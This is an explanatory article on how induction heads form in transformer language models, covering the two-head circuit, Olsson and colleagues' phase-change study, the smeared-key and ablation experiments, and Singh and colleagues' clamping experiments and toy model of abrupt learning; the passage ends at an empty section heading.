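# How induction heads form during training, and how far such origin stories extend to other in-context learning

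## What an induction head does and what it means to trace its origin

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most of today's language models. It continues patterns from earlier in the same text. If A was followed by B and then appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found these heads by taking apart very small transformers, and named them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The name alludes to inductive reasoning, here the expectation that whatever followed A before will follow it again.

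Induction heads form abruptly and early in training, during a short period that researchers call the phase change. Because researchers also know what the finished mechanism looks like, they can watch it form and intervene as it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that people specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out how a particular mechanism formed.

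### Tokens, loss and attention

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vocabulary in Elhage and colleagues' models has about 50,000 tokens. The name "Ralph" with a space in front of it can be a single token, but straight after a quotation mark it splits into "R" and "alph". At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, in small steps that lower the average loss over a large amount of text.

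Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a series of layers adds to that vector. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum at each position the residual stream. What an early layer writes there stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. A standard layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues had little success understanding MLPs and left them out, so their detailed account applies to models much simpler than those in use.

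The attention part consists of several attention heads that work side by side. From the residual stream x at position i, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying x with a matrix of weights:

q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

It then takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at every position so far. A function called softmax converts the results into attention weights A_ij, which are positive and add up to one. The output at position i is a weighted sum of values, passed through a last matrix:

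output_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j

A head "attends to" position j when A_ij is large. Queries and keys determine where the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it carries over and how that affects the prediction. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable, and the induction circuit depends on this separability.

### Why one layer is not enough

Most readers of the text "Anna Berg met Tom. Anna" would guess that "Berg" comes next. In this example, each word and the full stop count as one token, "Anna" is A, and "Berg" is B.

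An ordinary one-layer model has no general way to make that guess. At the second "Anna", a head would have to attend to "Berg" and copy it. But in the first layer, the key at "Berg" encodes only the token itself and at most some information about its position, not the "Anna" before it. The head could instead attend to the first "Anna", whose key does match. It would then copy "Anna".

Elhage and colleagues report that single-layer heads learn skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if *source* occurred somewhere earlier and the current token is *destination*, raise the probability of *out*". Such a head makes characteristic mistakes because it has to store the rule in two factors, roughly f₁(source, destination) × f₂(source, out). A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. In the one-layer model that the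 team examined most closely, 10 of 12 heads mainly copied, meaning that they raised the probability of the token they attended to. They attended only to tokens that, based on patterns in the training text, could plausibly follow the current one. If "Berg" had often followed "Anna" there, a copying head might get the example right, but it would have no basis for predicting the second name in a pair that the training text never put together.

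In one near-exception, some heads attend from the fragment "R" back to the whole-word token " Ralph" and predict "alph". This resembles induction, but it works only because the earlier token contains the answer.

### The two-head circuit

A second layer removes the obstacle. The first layer now contains a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one just before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream at the current position. At "Berg" it adds the information that the previous token was "Anna", and at "met" that the previous token was "Berg". The residual stream at each position then holds information about both the current token and the one before it.

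The induction head is in the second layer. At the second "Anna", its query represents the current token. Its keys use the marks, so the query best matches the key at "Berg", where the mark is "Anna came before", and most of the attention goes there. The value at that position carries the token "Berg", and the output matrix turns it into a higher logit for "Berg". The head doesn't use the attended token's identity to find the position, but that identity determines what the head adds to the prediction. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

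Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the output of one head feeds the keys of another. It doesn't depend on the specific names Anna and Berg. To test this, the team gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on such input, but the induction heads still attended to the right places.

An induction circuit needs at least two heads, and real models often have more elaborate circuits. After publication, the team found a software error behind one of its diagrams, and the corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. This would let them match on more than one preceding token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, saw evidence of an alternative to the shifted key in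 GPT-2, an earlier language model from OpenAI. There, an earlier head attends from the current A to the previous A and copies the previous A's position. The induction head then attends to the position after that, where B is.

### Recognising an induction head by its behaviour

Olsson and colleagues wanted to find induction heads in models with billions of weights and with MLPs, where reading a circuit off the weights is far harder. They therefore defined an induction head by two behaviors on a repeated sequence of random tokens. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that followed the current token when it last appeared. In copying, the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. This definition also covers both the shifted-key design and the one in GPT-2.

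Each property has a score. For the prefix-matching score, the team drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated the sequence four times and put a start token in front. The score is the head's average attention from each token to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats, averaged over ten such sequences. A head that spread its attention evenly would score a few hundredths at most, and a perfect prefix matcher would score close to 1. The tokens need to be random because, on ordinary prose, a head that merely attends to words that often follow the current one could be mistaken for an induction head.

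The scores form a continuum, so the line between induction heads and other heads is partly a matter of choice, although a clear group of heads scores well above chance. In small attention-only models, the prefix-matching score agrees well with a measure computed directly from the weights. This connects the behavioural definition to the two-head circuit, but for large models the connection is an extrapolation.

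A head can qualify as an induction head on random tokens and still be mostly useful to the model for something else. In a model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 that also helps with translation. When a sentence appears in English and then in French, the head attends from the French text to the English word whose translation comes next. Its copying score was only 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1.

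### Two meanings of in-context learning

Induction heads interest researchers largely because of in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text in the prompt to predict better while its weights stay the same. Olsson and colleagues distinguish two ways of measuring it, and conflating them causes much confusion.

One way to measure in-context learning is to compare the loss at different positions in a text. Later tokens are generally easier to predict because the model has more text to go on. The in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token of a context minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means that the model gains more from context. If a model has a loss of 2.6 nats at the 50th token and 2.2 at the 500th, its score is −0.4, which means that the probability it gives the right token is about one and a half times as high at the later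 position, in the geometric mean. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

The other way is few-shot learning, where the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model has to do the task on a new case. This sense became prominent with GPT-3, and it is what many people mean by in-context learning.

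An induction head lowers the loss at later positions almost by definition, because names, technical terms and stock phrases recur, and a longer text offers more earlier occurrences to match. Its contribution to few-shot learning is less obvious. If a prompt gives French translations for "dog", "house" and "bread" and then asks for "river", literal copying cannot produce the answer, because it appears nowhere earlier. Olsson and colleagues regard repeating an arbitrary sequence as a simple form of few-shot learning, and they suggest that the same heads might do more by working on more abstract representations. That hypothesis about large models needs its own evidence. Even a large improvement in a model's in-context learning score does not by itself show that the model has become better at learning tasks from examples.

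### Two timescales, two kinds of explanation

"Learning" here refers to two processes that run at very different speeds. During training, the weights change until the model contains a previous-token head and an induction head that work together. Within a single prompt, the weights stay fixed, and the finished circuit picks up from a few words that "Berg" follows "Anna". Olsson and colleagues describe this second process as induction "over the context, rather than over the training data". The model therefore learns from the prompt that "Berg" follows "Anna", but explaining how it came to have a circuit that can do this requires looking at the training run.

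The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon drew a distinction in 1984 that helps keep these inquiries apart. An etiological explanation gives the causal history of a phenomenon, while a constitutive explanation describes what goes on inside it. Salmon left the constitutive side undeveloped, and Carl Craver was among those who later developed it. *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Craver co-wrote, illustrates the distinction with an expanding balloon. The etiological explanation is that the temperature rose. The constitutive explanation is that the gas molecules move faster on average and push harder against the balloon's skin.

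A constitutive explanation of the prediction "Berg" describes the two heads and how they work together. An origin (or etiological) explanation describes how and why training produced those heads. It has to explain the circuit's existence rather than the single prediction, because the prediction's causal history includes the earlier words of the prompt, and tracing that history leads back to how the circuit works.

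An origin explanation can be informative without being complete. According to the Encyclopedia entry, smoking explains lung cancer even for someone who cannot describe the biological steps between them. By the same standard, a finding that induction heads form only when the training text has a certain property would still explain their origin, though incompletely, if nobody knew how the text shapes the weights.

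The two kinds call for different experiments. For the constitutive kind, the natural tool is ablation, which switches off part of a trained model to see what depends on it. Olsson and colleagues did this more than 50,000 times, each time setting one head's output to zero and measuring the loss again. In the version they relied on most, they first ran the intact model and saved all its attention patterns, then forced the ablated model to use them. This isolates a head's direct contribution to the prediction, so it would understate the importance of a previous-token head, which contributes to the induction circuit by changing where a later head attends. Ablation can also understate a head's importance when other heads do the same job.

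Even careful ablation of a finished model gives no direct evidence about why training built the ablated part. A head may have formed because it served one purpose and now serve another, and two models could reach the same circuit by different routes. Researchers can learn more from checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, which show the order in which things appeared. But order alone does not establish a cause. The Encyclopedia entry gives the example of Wednesday, which follows Tuesday but is not caused by it.

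To show that a factor causes induction heads to form, researchers have to change that factor, train again, and compare the result with an unaltered run. Olsson and colleagues made one such change before training began. They let every head form its key as an adjustable blend of the keys at the current and previous positions, so a single head could use the shifted key without an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change developed the large gain from context that ordinary one-layer models lack. The result supports the view that ordinary one-layer models lack this gain because they lack the shifted key. It leaves open what in the text makes the circuit useful, and why the circuit forms so suddenly in two-layer models, which could build it from the start.

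## Thirty-four language models watched through training

In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues published the founding study of how induction heads form. They followed 34 transformers through training, with one training run per model. Their main aim was to show that induction heads carry out most of the in-context learning in transformers of every size. For models with MLPs, they looked for indirect evidence in the training process, which they compare to studying part of the brain by watching it develop or by examining patients with an injury there. These experiments therefore also provide evidence about how the heads form.

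The team made six arguments:

- Induction heads and in-context learning appear together during training.
- A change to the architecture that makes induction heads easier to build also changes when in-context learning appears.
- Switching the heads off in small models removes in-context learning.
- Some heads that copy random tokens also match more abstract patterns.
- The known circuit in small models explains why such heads should help.
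- Large models look like small ones on most of these measures, so the same mechanism probably operates in both.

Only the arguments from the altered architecture and from switching heads off rest on an intervention.

### The models and their checkpoints

Twelve of the models are small, with one to six layers and 12 heads per layer. Six of these have only attention, and the other six also have MLPs. The team trained each one for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, for a total of 200 per model. Another six are full-scale models that Anthropic also used for other projects. They range from 4 layers and 13 million weights to 40 layers and 13 billion weights. Each has only 14 or 15 checkpoints, because the number of steps doubled from one checkpoint to the next. The remaining models repeat the small ones on a different dataset or test the change to the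 architecture.

The main dataset consisted of filtered web pages, internet books and some smaller sources, and about 10 percent of it was Python code. All models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order. This makes them easy to compare, but it also means the 34 runs are not independent. If something in the order of the text triggered the phase change, it could have done so in many models at once. The best check on this is the second dataset, which consists only of internet books. The small models trained on it went through the same phase change.

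At each checkpoint, the team ran the model on the same 10,000 texts, each 512 tokens long, and recorded the loss at every token. They also computed every head's prefix-matching score.

### What happens in the window

Before the phase change, the models predict the 500th token less than 0.15 nats better than the 50th. Afterwards the gap is about 0.4 nats, and it stays roughly there for the rest of training. This means the probability they give the right token is about 49 percent higher at the later position, up from at most about 16 percent higher before the change. The change takes place roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, which Olsson and colleagues estimate to be 1 to 2 percent of the way through training for the large models. More than 75 percent of the final gap forms in this window.

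The in-context learning score is negative when context improves a model's predictions, so it falls to about −0.4 during the phase change. Olsson and colleagues reverse the subtraction when they describe the jump, and report the same improvement as a rise to 0.4.

The jump also appears in how quickly the loss falls as the position in the text increases, a measure that does not single out two positions. Before the phase change, the loss largely stops falling at around the 50th token, whereas afterwards it keeps falling beyond that point.

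Induction heads form in the same window: the prefix-matching scores of some heads rise abruptly just as the gain from context does. The training loss normally falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, but during the phase change it briefly falls faster again, which produces a small bump in the curve. The team found no other point in training where the curve stopped flattening steadily.

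The overall loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, so a visible bump means that predictions changed across a great deal of text. An ability that matters for only a few tokens, such as arithmetic, would leave no visible trace. Barez and colleagues note that most abrupt changes are too small to show up in the overall loss, so a smooth curve is no evidence that learning was gradual throughout.

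The team also tracked each model's overall behaviour. At every checkpoint, they listed the model's loss on one token from each of the 10,000 texts. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these lists vary most. Plotted along those two directions, the checkpoints form a path that turns sharply during the phase change.

One-layer models are the exception. They never develop induction heads, and they gain little from context at any point in training. Their loss curves have no bump, and their paths don't turn. Among the small models, the loss curves of the deeper ones first separate from the one-layer curve at the phase change. The exception fits the finding that an ordinary transformer needs two layers to build the circuit. Olsson and colleagues nevertheless consider it weak evidence by itself, since one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many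 ways.

The training schedule alone cannot explain the phase change, because the one-layer models went through the same schedule and did not have one. Olsson and colleagues also report that the window in which the change occurs does not match any scheduled change in the training settings. But for the small models they also place the phase change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, was still rising until 1.5 billion. This overlap could in principle matter.

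### Which predictions get better and which get worse

To see what the models had learned, the team compared the models' predictions on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the differences occur where tokens repeat.

The name "The Dursleys" takes up four tokens and appears several times in the paragraph. The last token, "leys", becomes much easier to predict during the phase change, because the model can now use the earlier occurrences to predict it. In the first mention of "Mrs Potter", the loss at "Potter" goes up. "Mrs" has appeared twice before, both times followed by "Dursley", so after the phase change the model predicts "D", the first token of "Dursley".

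The mistake is more informative than the success. A model that was simply getting better at English would also have got better at "leys", but it would have had no reason to get worse at "Potter". A mechanism that repeats whatever followed the same token last time makes exactly this mistake. The team offer the paragraph only as an illustration. It shows that the models began to behave as if they had induction heads, but not that all of the gain from context comes from them.

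### The smeared-key experiment

Because the evidence so far is observational, the team also changed the architecture in a way that should make induction heads easier to form, and examined the effect on in-context learning.

The change concerns the keys, which in an ordinary transformer depend on a previous-token head for the mark "Anna came before". In the altered models, the key that head h uses at position j is a blend of two keys:

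new k_j = σ(α_h) k_j + (1 − σ(α_h)) k_{j−1}

Here α_h is an extra number learned for each head, and the function σ turns it into a value between 0 and 1. If σ(α_h) is 1, the head works as usual. If it is 0, the head uses the previous position's key, so the key at "Berg" is the one that "Anna" would normally have. At the second "Anna", the query then matches the key at "Berg". The value at "Berg" is unchanged, so the head copies "Berg". The team call these "smeared keys". They make induction possible in a single layer without forcing any head to perform it.

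Olsson and colleagues worked out in advance what different hypotheses predict. If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If induction heads are one of several major sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

The results matched the first prediction. With smeared keys, one-layer models developed the large gain from context, and two-layer models developed it earlier than they did without smeared keys. Olsson and colleagues write that the gain also came earlier in models with more than two layers, but they present smeared-key results only for one- and two-layer models.

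The two-layer result is the more interesting one for the origin of induction heads. An ordinary two-layer model has everything it needs to form them, but it takes longer to do so. This suggests that some of the delay comes from having to build a previous-token head and connect it to a head in the next layer.

Smeared keys give every head access to the previous token, and a head could use that for purposes other than induction, such as learning that a particular pair of earlier tokens makes some third token more likely. The experiment alone cannot distinguish such uses from induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain from context, but add that in a large model other mechanisms may contribute, and the mechanism may change later in training.

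### Switching heads off in small models

Olsson and colleagues consider their ablations by far their strongest evidence. They switched off heads one at a time in the small attention-only models and found that induction heads produced almost all of the gain from context, from the start of the phase change until the end of training.

The result is easiest to interpret in models without MLPs. Apart from a rescaling, the logits in such a model are the sum of one term from each head and one term that depends only on the current token, so all in-context learning must come from the heads. Removing one head at a time, with the attention patterns held fixed, is therefore a reasonable way to measure how much each head contributes.

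In models with MLPs, the contributions of individual heads no longer add up so neatly. Switching off a head might disturb an MLP that has little to do with the head's normal function. An MLP might also work almost as well with one of two heads as with both, which would hide the importance of each. For small models with MLPs, the team therefore treats the ablations as proof that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only as suggestive evidence that they account for most of it.

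The team also tested whether ablation reverses the phase change. They compared a model's losses on 10,000 sampled tokens at the start and end of the window to find the direction in which its predictions moved. Removing an induction head moved the predictions in the opposite direction.

Some of the ablations gave odd results. In the small attention-only models, switching off most of the other heads increased the gain from context. The team's explanation is that a model can predict many tokens from either general knowledge or the context. When removing a head makes the model worse at ordinary prediction, more tokens remain for the context to help with, so the in-context learning score, which is the gap between the 50th and the 500th token, grows. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads changes the score in the opposite direction from removing the others, and the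 team has no explanation for this.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the two-head circuit independently in a comment that accompanies the study. He replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer attention-only models with idealised ones and measured how much of the increase in loss from a full ablation this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending exactly to the previous token avoided 99 percent of the increase. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches avoided about 65 percent, and adding matches on two preceding tokens avoided another 10 percent. The description of the induction head is therefore good but incomplete, even in a very small model.

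### From small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the six full-scale models because the compute required grows faster than model size. They estimate that it grows with the number of weights to the power of 1.33, so a full set of ablations for the 13-billion-weight model would take about ten thousand times as much compute as one for the 13-million-weight model.

The record of their training is also much coarser. The four smaller full-scale models have checkpoints at 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 steps, or 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Only the second of these lies inside the window from 2.5 to 5 billion. Induction heads and the gain from context both appeared between the same two or three checkpoints, but the measurements are too sparse to show which came first, or whether the two curves rise together as they do in the small models. Olsson and colleagues note that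 a coincidence in time is less surprising with only 15 points.

The other three arguments help fill the gap, though none involves an intervention. One is that some heads in the 13-billion-weight model do more than literal copying. The team wrote lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", each combining a month or colour with an animal or fruit, followed by a number that labels the combination. At the colon, one head directs about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines of the right category, compared with about 25 percent if it attended evenly to four equally common categories. On random tokens the same head has a prefix-matching score of 0.94 and a copying score of 0.69, so it also counts as an induction head. This looks like learning a task from examples, but the team picked out a few heads and tasks and did not switch the heads off. Other researchers have since argued that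 a different kind of head matters more for few-shot learning.

Another argument is based on how the circuit works. A longer text gives an induction head more to match, so these heads should contribute something to in-context learning in a model of any size, but this does not establish how much. The researchers make a stronger claim for two-layer attention-only models, where the only other candidate they see is ordinary copying heads. One-layer models also have copying heads but lack the large gain in in-context learning.

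The last argument extrapolates from small models to large ones. Models from two layers up to 13 billion weights all go through a phase change, and the gain from context is roughly the same across models, both before the change and after it. Olsson and colleagues ask where the mechanism would change, if it does, and why none of their measurements shows it. But some of their measurements do change with size. Induction heads sit in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of the 24-layer and 40-layer models. In models with more than 16 layers, the team also found a few heads that attend to the same places as induction heads but lower the logit of the token there. These differences do not refute the extrapolation, but they make it less safe to assume that nothing important changes as models grow.

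The table gives the team's ratings of how strongly each argument supports the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. A dash marks a case they did not rate.

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance at the same time | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
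| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| Abstract pattern matching | – | – | Plausibility |
| Known circuit | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Extrapolation from small models | – | – | Analogy |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute some of the gain, as strong and causal in both groups of small models. In large models it rates the evidence as medium, based on correlation and knowledge of the mechanism.

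### A shared cause for both changes

The case for a causal link in large models depends on timing. Induction heads and the gain from context appear abruptly and together in model after model, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But a third change could produce both, a possibility that Olsson and colleagues raise against their own hypothesis. They suggest that the phase change may be the point at which a model learns to compose layers, so that a head in one layer can use what a head in an earlier layer has written into the residual stream. Induction heads need this ability, and so might many other mechanisms that help a model use context. All of them could then appear together, and induction heads would be a reliable sign of the gain from context but might provide only a small part of it.

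This explanation fits the observations from the large models as well as the original hypothesis does. It also predicts the jump in the score, the bump in the loss and the rise in prefix-matching scores. Better checkpoints would not distinguish the two explanations, since the shared cause could operate within a very short time.

The objection is much weaker for the small attention-only models. If other mechanisms provided a large part of the gain, that part would remain after induction heads were switched off, and it does not. The smeared-key models also cast doubt on the objection. A one-layer model cannot compose layers, yet it developed a large gain from context once its heads could use the previous token's key. The general ability to compose layers is therefore not necessary for the large gain, although an ordinary transformer needs it to build the induction circuit.

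Neither result rules out the objection for large models. A model with 40 layers of 40 heads can hold many kinds of composition that a model with 24 heads cannot. Olsson and colleagues write that, above a certain size, other heads that depend on composition could together account for more of the improvement than induction heads do, and they regard this as the most compelling alternative to their view. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) later changed the training data of models with up to 160 million weights to slow down or speed up the formation of induction heads. The in-context learning score moved with the formation of these heads, but they too accept that a hidden common cause remains possible.

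The answer also affects what an explanation of the origin of in-context learning should cover. If induction heads are the main source of the gain, explaining why they form also explains why in-context learning appears when it does. If the shared cause is the ability to compose layers, the explanation has to begin with that ability, and induction heads are only one of its consequences.

### A constant score and a changing model

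After the phase change, the in-context learning score barely changes with further training. It stays at about −0.4 in both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion weights. Olsson and colleagues warn against the simplest interpretation, that models acquire their capacity for in-context learning once and then keep it unchanged.

The score is the difference between two losses, both of which keep falling. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th just after the phase change, and 2.5 and 2.1 at the end of training. The score is −0.4 both times. But by the end, the model already predicts the easy tokens well at the 50th position, so reducing the loss by another 0.4 nats is probably harder than it was before, and new mechanisms may contribute to it.

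Large models predict better than small ones at every position in the text, but they gain almost all of this advantage very early, most of it within the first ten tokens. After that, large and small models improve by about the same amount. The researchers do not know why the growing ability of the models and the growing difficulty of the remaining predictions balance so exactly.

Olsson and colleagues therefore consider the case for induction heads stronger at the phase change than at the end of training. One sign of later change appears in their small six-layer attention-only model, where an unusual head develops in the second half of training. It is not an induction head, and the team could not say what it does, but switching it off has an effect similar to reversing the phase change. Researchers have since followed heads in much larger models well past the phase change to find out whether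 they keep their original role.

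## Why induction heads form suddenly in small transformers

Smeared keys explain part of the delay before induction heads form, but not why they then form so abruptly. In principle, an ordinary two-layer transformer could improve its previous-token head and its induction head a little at a time, and the loss would fall steadily. The usual guess was that neither head lowers the loss without the other, so training improves each one only slowly until both are partly in place. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) tested this by intervening in the circuit as it formed. It found that a third part, which copies the attended token into the prediction, has to develop alongside the other two. Most earlier work had treated this copying as easy.

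### A task that only the context can solve

The team replaced natural text with a very small task. Each sequence has five items: an image, its label, another image, its label, and then one of the two images again. The model has to give the repeated image's label. The images come from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and the main experiments used one image for each of 50 characters, or classes. The team redrew each character's label from five options for every sequence, so storing character-label pairs in the weights would not help. In the earlier example, the repeated image corresponds to the second "Anna" and the correct label to "Berg".

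The model had two attention-only layers with eight heads each, and only its final prediction counted towards the loss. The learning rate was constant, so a rising rate could not have played a part, as it may have in Olsson and colleagues' small models. A run of one million sequences took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so the team could repeat the training many times, changing one thing each time.

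Early in training, accuracy rose to about 50 percent and stayed there. Guessing among the five labels at random would give 20 percent. The model had learned to give the two labels in the prompt about equal probability and rule out the other three, which corresponds to a loss of 0.69 nats. The loss then dropped sharply to nearly zero and accuracy reached 99.99 percent. The model did almost as well on 100 characters it had never seen, and on two label pairs, of the ten possible, that were held out of training. It had therefore learned a general procedure rather than simply memorising the 78,400 training sequences.

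To see whether induction heads caused the drop, the team measured each second-layer head's induction strength, defined as its attention from the final image to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. All eight heads gained induction strength as the loss fell, and head 3 was both the earliest and the strongest. First-layer heads contributed directly to the prediction before the drop, but by the end, cutting that direct path lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

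### A product of factors

Singh and colleagues explain the abruptness with a toy model in which several quantities multiply. Its logic is easiest to follow with single numbers. Suppose that a circuit works only as well as the product of three numbers a, b and c, and that the ideal product is 1. The loss is

L = ½ (1 − abc)²

Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, each number changes at a rate equal to the downward slope of the loss in its direction:

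da/dt = bc (1 − abc)

with matching equations for b and c. The speed of a depends on b and c. If all three start at 0.1, a begins to grow at a rate of only 0.01, because the other two are too small for a change in a to affect the product much. If b and c were already at 1, it would begin at 0.9.

When all three start from the same value, they stay equal, and their common value x follows dx/dt = x²(1 − x³). While x is small, 1 − x³ is close to 1, so 1/x falls by about one per unit of time. As x grows from 0.1 to 0.5, 1/x falls from 10 to 2, which would take 8 time units at that rate. The factor 1 − x³ slows the growth slightly, so it takes about 8.1.

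If c stays fixed at 1 from the start, the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x²). Early growth is then exponential, and the same increase takes about 1.7 units of time. If both b and c stay fixed at 1, a grows at a rate equal to its remaining distance from 1, dx/dt = 1 − x, and the increase takes about 0.6 units. The table gives the time a factor takes to reach 0.5.

| Factors learned together | Starting from 0.1 | Starting from 0.01 |
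|---|---|---|
| Three | 8.1 | 98 |
| Two | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| One | 0.6 | 0.7 |

With a single factor, starting from a smaller value barely lengthens the wait. With two factors, starting ten times lower adds about 2.3 units of time. With three, it makes the wait about twelve times as long.

When the three factors start at 0.01, the loss takes 98 units of time to fall from 0.50 to 0.38, then only another 1.4 to fall to 0.04. During those 1.4 units the factors grow from 0.5 to 0.9, which takes the same time wherever they began. On a plot of the whole run the drop looks like a step, although the equations contain no jump. The factors grow throughout the plateau, but the loss barely changes while they are small, because their product is tiny. With each factor at 0.2, the product is 0.008.

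Singh and colleagues' version uses three vectors and a loss over every product of their entries. They prove that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A network near such a point learns slowly until it has moved some distance away. A small step ε from the saddle point in the best direction lowers the loss by an amount of order ε² with two factors and ε³ with three, so the plateau lasts longer with three, and more factors would lengthen it further.

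The toy model shows only that smooth learning can produce an apparent jump, but it also suggests a test. If an abrupt drop comes from several parts that depend on each other, a network that starts with all but one of them should learn the last one smoothly. If a plateau and a drop remain, at least two unfinished parts are still interacting.

### Clamping the circuit during training

To run the test, the team divided the work of an induction circuit into five steps:

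1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. The same head copies that token's identity into the residual stream at the current position.
3. The second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream. The team call this routing.
4. The head matches its query to the key that carries the same identity.
5. The head copies the value at that position to the output.

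They then trained networks in which some of these steps were perfect from the start. In this method, called clamping, the researchers hold chosen activations at set values throughout training while the weights behind the remaining steps learn as usual. Unlike ablation, clamping shows how the rest of the network would have learned if a given part had been in place.

Fixing activations worked better than fixing weights. The team first tried freezing the first layer of a network that had already learned the task and training a new second layer on top of it. The second layer learned much faster when the frozen layer came from a network with the same random starting weights than when it came from one with different starting weights. A previous-token head can write its output into the residual stream in many equivalent ways, and a second layer suited to one of them has to adapt to another. The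 size of this effect led the team to count routing as a separate step.

The main experiments kept only one second-layer head, head 3, because the loss of a network with that head alone still plateaus and then drops. The table shows what was fixed and how the loss then changed.

| Steps fixed at their ideal | Left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
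| 1 | Steps 2 to 5 | Plateau and drop, much as before |
| 1 and 2 | Steps 3 to 5 | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| 1, 2, 4 and the query and key part of 3 | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |
| 5 and the value part of 3 | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| 1, 2, 5 and the value part of 3 | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential fall |

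Forcing one first-layer head to attend perfectly to the previous token from the start of training changed the loss curve very little, so the delay before induction heads form does not come from learning that step alone. Researchers often treat this attention pattern as an early sign of an induction circuit.

Supplying the whole first layer took more care, because the second layer needs the previous token for its keys but the current token for its queries and values. Take the sequence A, 0, B, 1, A, where letters are images and digits are labels. The team first gave the second layer the sequence a perfect first layer would provide for matching, A, A, 0, B, A, and recorded where the head attended. They then ran the original sequence through the second layer with the recorded attention pattern, so that the head copied from the actual tokens. This makes the task a little easier than the real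 one, because the two kinds of information never share a vector. The drop still occurred, so the remaining steps must still have contained interacting parts.

In the copying experiment, the head put all its attention on the correct label from the first step, so the network only had to learn to turn that label into a prediction. The loss fell smoothly from the start, as it does for a single factor in the toy model. In the opposite experiment, the team used the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the output logits. This made copying perfect, but the loss still had a short plateau followed by a drop. Both mostly disappeared when the team also supplied the first layer.

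Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits produce the phase change: the previous-token layer (steps 1 and 2), matching (step 4 with the query and key part of step 3), and copying (step 5 with the value part of step 3). The evidence is strongest for copying, whose curve is clearly smooth, while the matching curve is only closer to smooth. No clamp left the previous-token layer as the only thing to learn, so they infer its role from how the other curves change when they supply that layer. The main pattern held in all five random initialisations they tried.

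In a partial clamp, the team fixed one head's attention so that it favoured the correct label only weakly, and left the other heads free to learn. As they weakened the preference, the loss curve changed from a smooth fall to a slower one and finally to the usual plateau and drop. When they instead forced the head to attend only to the wrong label, the loss fell smoothly again. The network had learned to copy both labels from the context and subtract the wrong one. This "anti-induction" circuit solves the task, but with more than two labels it never formed without the clamp. The team suspect this is because a half-finished version works for some pairs of labels and not for others.

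Clamping can also show whether a part of the circuit is slow to learn or is held back by the other parts. Checkpoints of an ordinary run can't show this. A common method is to take each checkpoint, make every other part perfect, and measure the remaining loss, which shows only when the part becomes good. In the scalar model, a reaches only about 0.2 after 5 time units of joint training from 0.1. Setting b and c to 1 at that moment leaves a loss of 0.32, and this loss falls late and quickly as training continues, which makes a look hard to learn. But if b and c had been 1 throughout, a would already have reached 0.99. The team found the same thing in their network. Copying seemed to appear as abruptly as the rest of the circuit when measured on checkpoints, but clamping showed that copying alone is learned smoothly.

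### More classes and more labels

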